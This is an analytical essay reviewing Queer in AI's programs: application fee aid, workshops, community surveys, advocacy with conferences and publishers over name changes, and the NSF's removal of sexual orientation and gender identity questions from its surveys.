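Graduate programs in North America and parts of Europe charge about $50 to $150 per application. Test fees, transcripts and translations can bring one round of applications to more than $1,000. Some universities waive their fees, but often only for certain applicants and after a lot of paperwork. If a student's parents cut off all support after learning that the student was gay, a form that asks about family income would make the student look financially comfortable, and correcting this would mean coming out to an admissions office.

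Queer in AI runs its program as mutual aid, in which members of a community help one another directly. The organizers don't try to decide who deserves help, and they ask for little proof. They also advise recipients on their applications and invite them to volunteer later.

The drawback is that when money runs short, it may go to whoever asks first. oSTEM and Queer in AI (2021) stopped taking applications that year because the budget had run out, and people who heard about the program late may have needed it more than those who heard early. The 2023 round had two deadlines, in November and February, which may have left some money for later applicants. The choice still seems sensible for grants this small, because checking everyone's finances would use up volunteers' time and bring back the paperwork that applicants were trying to avoid.

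Only 46 of the 160 recipients answered an optional feedback survey. Of those, 56% (about 26 people) said the aid let them take admissions tests, and 40% (about 18) said it kept them from having to skip groceries or bills. Most also said they could apply to more programs, about six more on average. This is plausible given the size of the grants, since six applications would cost $300 to $900 in fees. Two-thirds reported that the programs they wanted offered no fee waiver, and 10% had been afraid that asking for one would out them.

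The aid therefore seems to have met its short-term goal, at least for those who answered. The program's larger purpose was to bring more queer people into science, but Ovalle and colleagues don't report how many recipients got into graduate school. If Queer in AI had kept a waiting list in 2021, it could have compared people who applied just before the money ran out with those who applied just after. That would have been much better evidence than recipients' own estimates.

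Ovalle and colleagues also worry that the money supports rich universities and the testing industry, whose fees and exams keep poorer applicants out. They decided to provide it anyway because applicants needed help immediately. This seems right to me, since $127,772 is trivial to the institutions but a lot of money for the applicants. The group has also used its survey data to argue that departments should drop application fees and the GRE, a common entrance exam. ELLIS, a European doctoral program in AI, already requires neither.

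### Workshops and social events

Queer in AI held 13 workshops and 35 social events from 2017 to 2022. The program grew from a single meetup in the first year to 12 events in the last. Several hundred people attended in all. Nobody knows the exact number, because most events had no sign-up and the organizers deleted any names they collected. This protects people who aren't out but also makes the events harder to evaluate.

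Some workshops covered topics that rarely come up at AI conferences, such as queerness, caste and AI, the subject of a 2021 discussion. Talks on inclusive conferences and name changes came before the group's wider campaigns on both subjects. The organizers also provided live captions and paid for some people's travel and registration. They thought the fees for AAAI 2023, a large AI conference, were exorbitant, so they held an unofficial social event nearby.

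In 2022, members rated how welcome they felt at AI conferences at 3.38 out of 5 on average. Queer attendees rated the group's own workshops 4.16, and about 47% of them gave the top score. The gap between the two ratings doesn't measure the workshops' effect, because people who choose to attend a queer workshop probably expect to feel welcome there, and those who felt uncomfortable may not have come back.

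A better sign of wider change would be people feeling more welcome at the conferences themselves. *How to Make Virtual Conferences Queer-Friendly* (Pranav, Bleile and colleagues, 2021), the group's guide for organizers, reported an average of 3.46 from 129 survey responses. The later figure is slightly lower. The difference is too small to suggest that conferences got worse, especially as different people answered, but there is no sign of improvement either.

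### The community survey

The group's 2021–22 community survey had 252 respondents. About 77% named a lack of community as an obstacle to their careers in AI, and 74% named a lack of role models. Two-thirds reported at least one safety incident in 2021, ranging from jokes to stalking. Around 80% said mental health problems had impaired their research or studies.

Some of these figures seem to be based on far fewer than 252 people, since every question was optional. The percentages for individual safety incidents all fit 140 respondents, and those for mental health fit 149. The 48% who reported jokes or innuendo would be 67 people. If members with nothing to report tended to skip the question, the true rate is lower.

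Among members who couldn't afford to attend conferences, 88% were people of color, transgender, neurodivergent or disabled. These groups also make up much of the community. If the traits were unrelated to one another, about two-thirds of all respondents would have at least one of them. Comparing the two figures suggests that money is a bigger obstacle for these members, though the difference is smaller than it appears from the 88% alone.

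The survey can't show that Queer in AI's programs caused any change. The group sent it to its Slack members and past event attendees and posted it on its website, so someone who tried one event and never returned was unlikely to answer. The survey also had no comparison group of similar researchers who had no contact with Queer in AI. If fewer people reported a lack of community the next year, the events might be the reason, but so might the end of pandemic restrictions or an influx of members from friendlier workplaces. The number of respondents had grown almost fivefold since 2018, so each survey describes a different set of people.

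The survey answers are better evidence that some queer researchers need help. Even a biased sample can reveal a problem that conference organizers had missed, and Queer in AI mostly used the survey to find such problems.

### Advice to conferences

Most of the recommendations concern how research institutions are run, such as how a conference registers people or a publisher corrects a name, rather than regulating AI models.

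Conferences should collect less personal data. Pranav and colleagues advise organizers to ask for pronouns, which people use in conversation, and to leave gender off the form unless they need it for statistics. In their survey, 92% of respondents whose gender differed from the one assigned to them at birth preferred to enter pronouns. Both questions should be optional and let people write their own answers. A conference may need someone's legal name for a visa letter, but it should ask for the name only then and use it only for that.

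Other advice came from failures at online conferences. Some chat software blocked the words "queer" and "lesbian", so organizers should check the list of banned words before an event. They should also hide the member lists of queer chat channels, since a public list would out everyone on it.

Pranav and colleagues want conferences to publicize their codes of conduct, make violations easy to report, and keep handling reports after the event ends. They say speakers should be paid according to their workload, not their seniority, and that financial help should cover costs such as internet access and care for dependents as well as registration.

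Ovalle and colleagues report that the group helped ICML, NeurIPS, NAACL, EMNLP and other conferences revise their registration forms and diversity surveys. Queer in AI's organizers sometimes had to threaten to withdraw their events before anything changed. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the guide has seen "relatively modest adoption". A few large conferences may have taken some of the advice while most others took little, but the paper doesn't count how many follow each recommendation, and its evidence is the group's own account. Ovalle and colleagues also acknowledge that the guide says too little about disability and is mostly about online events. Volunteers have translated it into 17 languages, so language is probably not the main obstacle to adoption.

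ACL (2026), the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, still recognizes Queer in AI and gave active membership in the group as a sample reason for requesting a fee waiver. NeurIPS still supports events for marginalized researchers, and *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Affinity Events* (Cintas, Sahni and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for Sydney, Paris and Atlanta this December. Sarthak Arora, one of the four organizers who wrote the announcement, is probably the Queer in AI paper's co-author of the same name. Queer in AI's part in NeurIPS 2026 is unconfirmed. None of this shows whether these conferences follow the guide's advice on forms or legal names.

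### Advice to publishers

Deadnaming means referring to a person, often a transgender person, by a former name without their consent. For example, a researcher may publish a paper, then transition and take a new name. Even if the publisher corrects its website, another scientist may copy the reference from an old file. The new paper's bibliography would then include the former name, which may out the researcher to readers.

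Ovalle and colleagues want publishers to correct names promptly, accept requests in any format and demand no documents. Publishers should remove the old name from every record they can change. A publisher might reasonably want to confirm that a request comes from the author, and could do so through the author's existing account instead of asking for a court order.

This campaign was more successful than the conference guide. Ovalle and colleagues report that most AI venues had name-change policies by early 2023. Queer in AI shares the credit with the Name Change Policy Working Group and others, and ACM had adopted a policy as early as 2019. Queer in AI's role seems clearest at NAACL and EMNLP, where it says it helped set up the name-change process.

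A policy doesn't guarantee quick corrections, however. Ovalle and colleagues complain that publishers can be very slow and that search engines keep showing old names. To deal with outdated references, Queer in AI built a tool that reads the bibliography in a paper's PDF and looks up each title in the ACL Anthology, dblp and arXiv, three large online collections of papers or publication records. If the author names in the bibliography differ from those it finds, the tool prompts the writer to check them.

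The Association for Computational Linguistics built this checker into the system that prepares accepted papers for publication. It is probably the group's most practical reform, because authors can benefit from it without knowing about deadnaming. It also catches ordinary mistakes, such as a missing co-author. But it only works if those databases have the right name, and an author can presumably ignore the prompt. Ovalle and colleagues don't report how many errors it has caught. They hoped other conferences would adopt it too.

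### Counting queer scientists

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research and also collects statistics on who works in science. According to Columbia News' *The National Science Foundation’s Progress With LGBTQ+ Data Opens Doors*, Congress and federal agencies use these statistics to decide which underrepresented groups to help, so a group that nobody counts will find it harder to argue for help.

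Queer in AI wrote to the NSF to criticize it for leaving questions on sexual orientation and gender identity out of its surveys. The group cited its own findings on harassment and offered advice on collecting the data safely. Other scientists had been asking for the same questions since 2018.

They briefly got what they wanted. NCSES, the NSF's statistics center, tested the questions and considered assuring respondents that their universities would not see individual answers. FABBS (2024), a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, commended the center for adding such questions to the Survey of Earned Doctorates cycle that began in June 2024. The survey covers new PhD graduates. That August, the NSF called for better evidence on LGBTQ people's participation in science in a *Dear Colleague Letter* (2024).

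After President Trump took office in January 2025, the NSF removed both questions and went back to offering only "male" and "female", Langin (2025) reported in *Sexual orientation, gender options cut from U.S. Ph.D. graduate survey*. A member of the public objected that no order forbade asking about sexual orientation and that other agencies still asked. NCSES (2025) replied that earlier orders encouraging such questions had been repealed, and also cited its own "programmatic needs", which it did not explain. The objection seems sound, because the repeal removed a reason to ask about sexual orientation but did not ban asking.

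Many other federal agencies soon joined the NSF in dropping questions on sexual orientation and gender identity. The Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026) identified about 360 federal data collections that dropped at least one such question between January 2025 and January 2026. Most of the removals concerned gender identity, but at least 60 collections also lost questions on sexual orientation. Agencies made 83% of the removals through a procedure for minor changes, which let them avoid formal public comment. In October 2026, The Advocate's *LGBTQ+ people are everywhere. Trump is cutting the data that shows it* (2026) warned that the damage to research would outlast the administration.

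The reversal also shows a conflict in the group's advice. Ovalle and colleagues warn that collecting data on queer people can endanger them, yet they want a government agency to collect more. Confidential, voluntary statistics are much safer than a conference's public list of attendees. But the people who answered in 2024 could not know how the next administration would treat them, and some queer scientists may reasonably decline to answer if the questions return.

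### Advice to researchers and AI developers

Ovalle and colleagues ask researchers who value participation to work with community organizations and study how they operate, including the dull administrative parts. They also want researchers to support several communities and to guard against the problems with hierarchy, access and funding that Queer in AI had.

It's hard to tell whether anyone has followed this advice, but there are many communities to support. Cintas and colleagues list a new Africa in AI workshop for 2026 and groups for researchers in the Global South and for Muslims in machine learning. The Muslim group's workshop grew from around 100 attendees at its first meeting to more than 300 in 2025. This growth shows that organizing around a shared identity can last at AI conferences, though Queer in AI can't take credit for it.

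*Rebuilding Trust*, an earlier Queer in AI paper by Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues (2021), is a better source of advice on AI systems themselves. Its five listed authors, who do not include Wang, argue that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves, and cite a 2018 case in which Amazon's face recognition matched several Black members of Congress with criminals. They want outsiders to test AI systems continually and marginalized people to have the power to change or stop a harmful project.

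Developers would publish datasheets and model cards to make outside testing possible. A datasheet describes how a dataset was collected and what it is suitable for, and a model card does much the same for a trained model. Ashwin and colleagues want users to opt in before a company collects their data, and to be able to correct or delete it later. A system should not sort people by gender unless they have agreed to the purpose, and then it should use the gender they give. For example, a music app would have no reason to guess a listener's gender, but a health app might ask for it and explain why.

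Ashwin and colleagues also want independent funding for organizations that monitor AI, because these organizations often get their money from the companies they monitor. Queer in AI had a similar problem, since companies provided most of its income. The paper's claim that trustworthy AI starts with funding groups like Queer in AI is therefore somewhat self-interested. It is also incomplete, because a more diverse field would probably notice more harms, but someone would still need the authority to make companies fix them.
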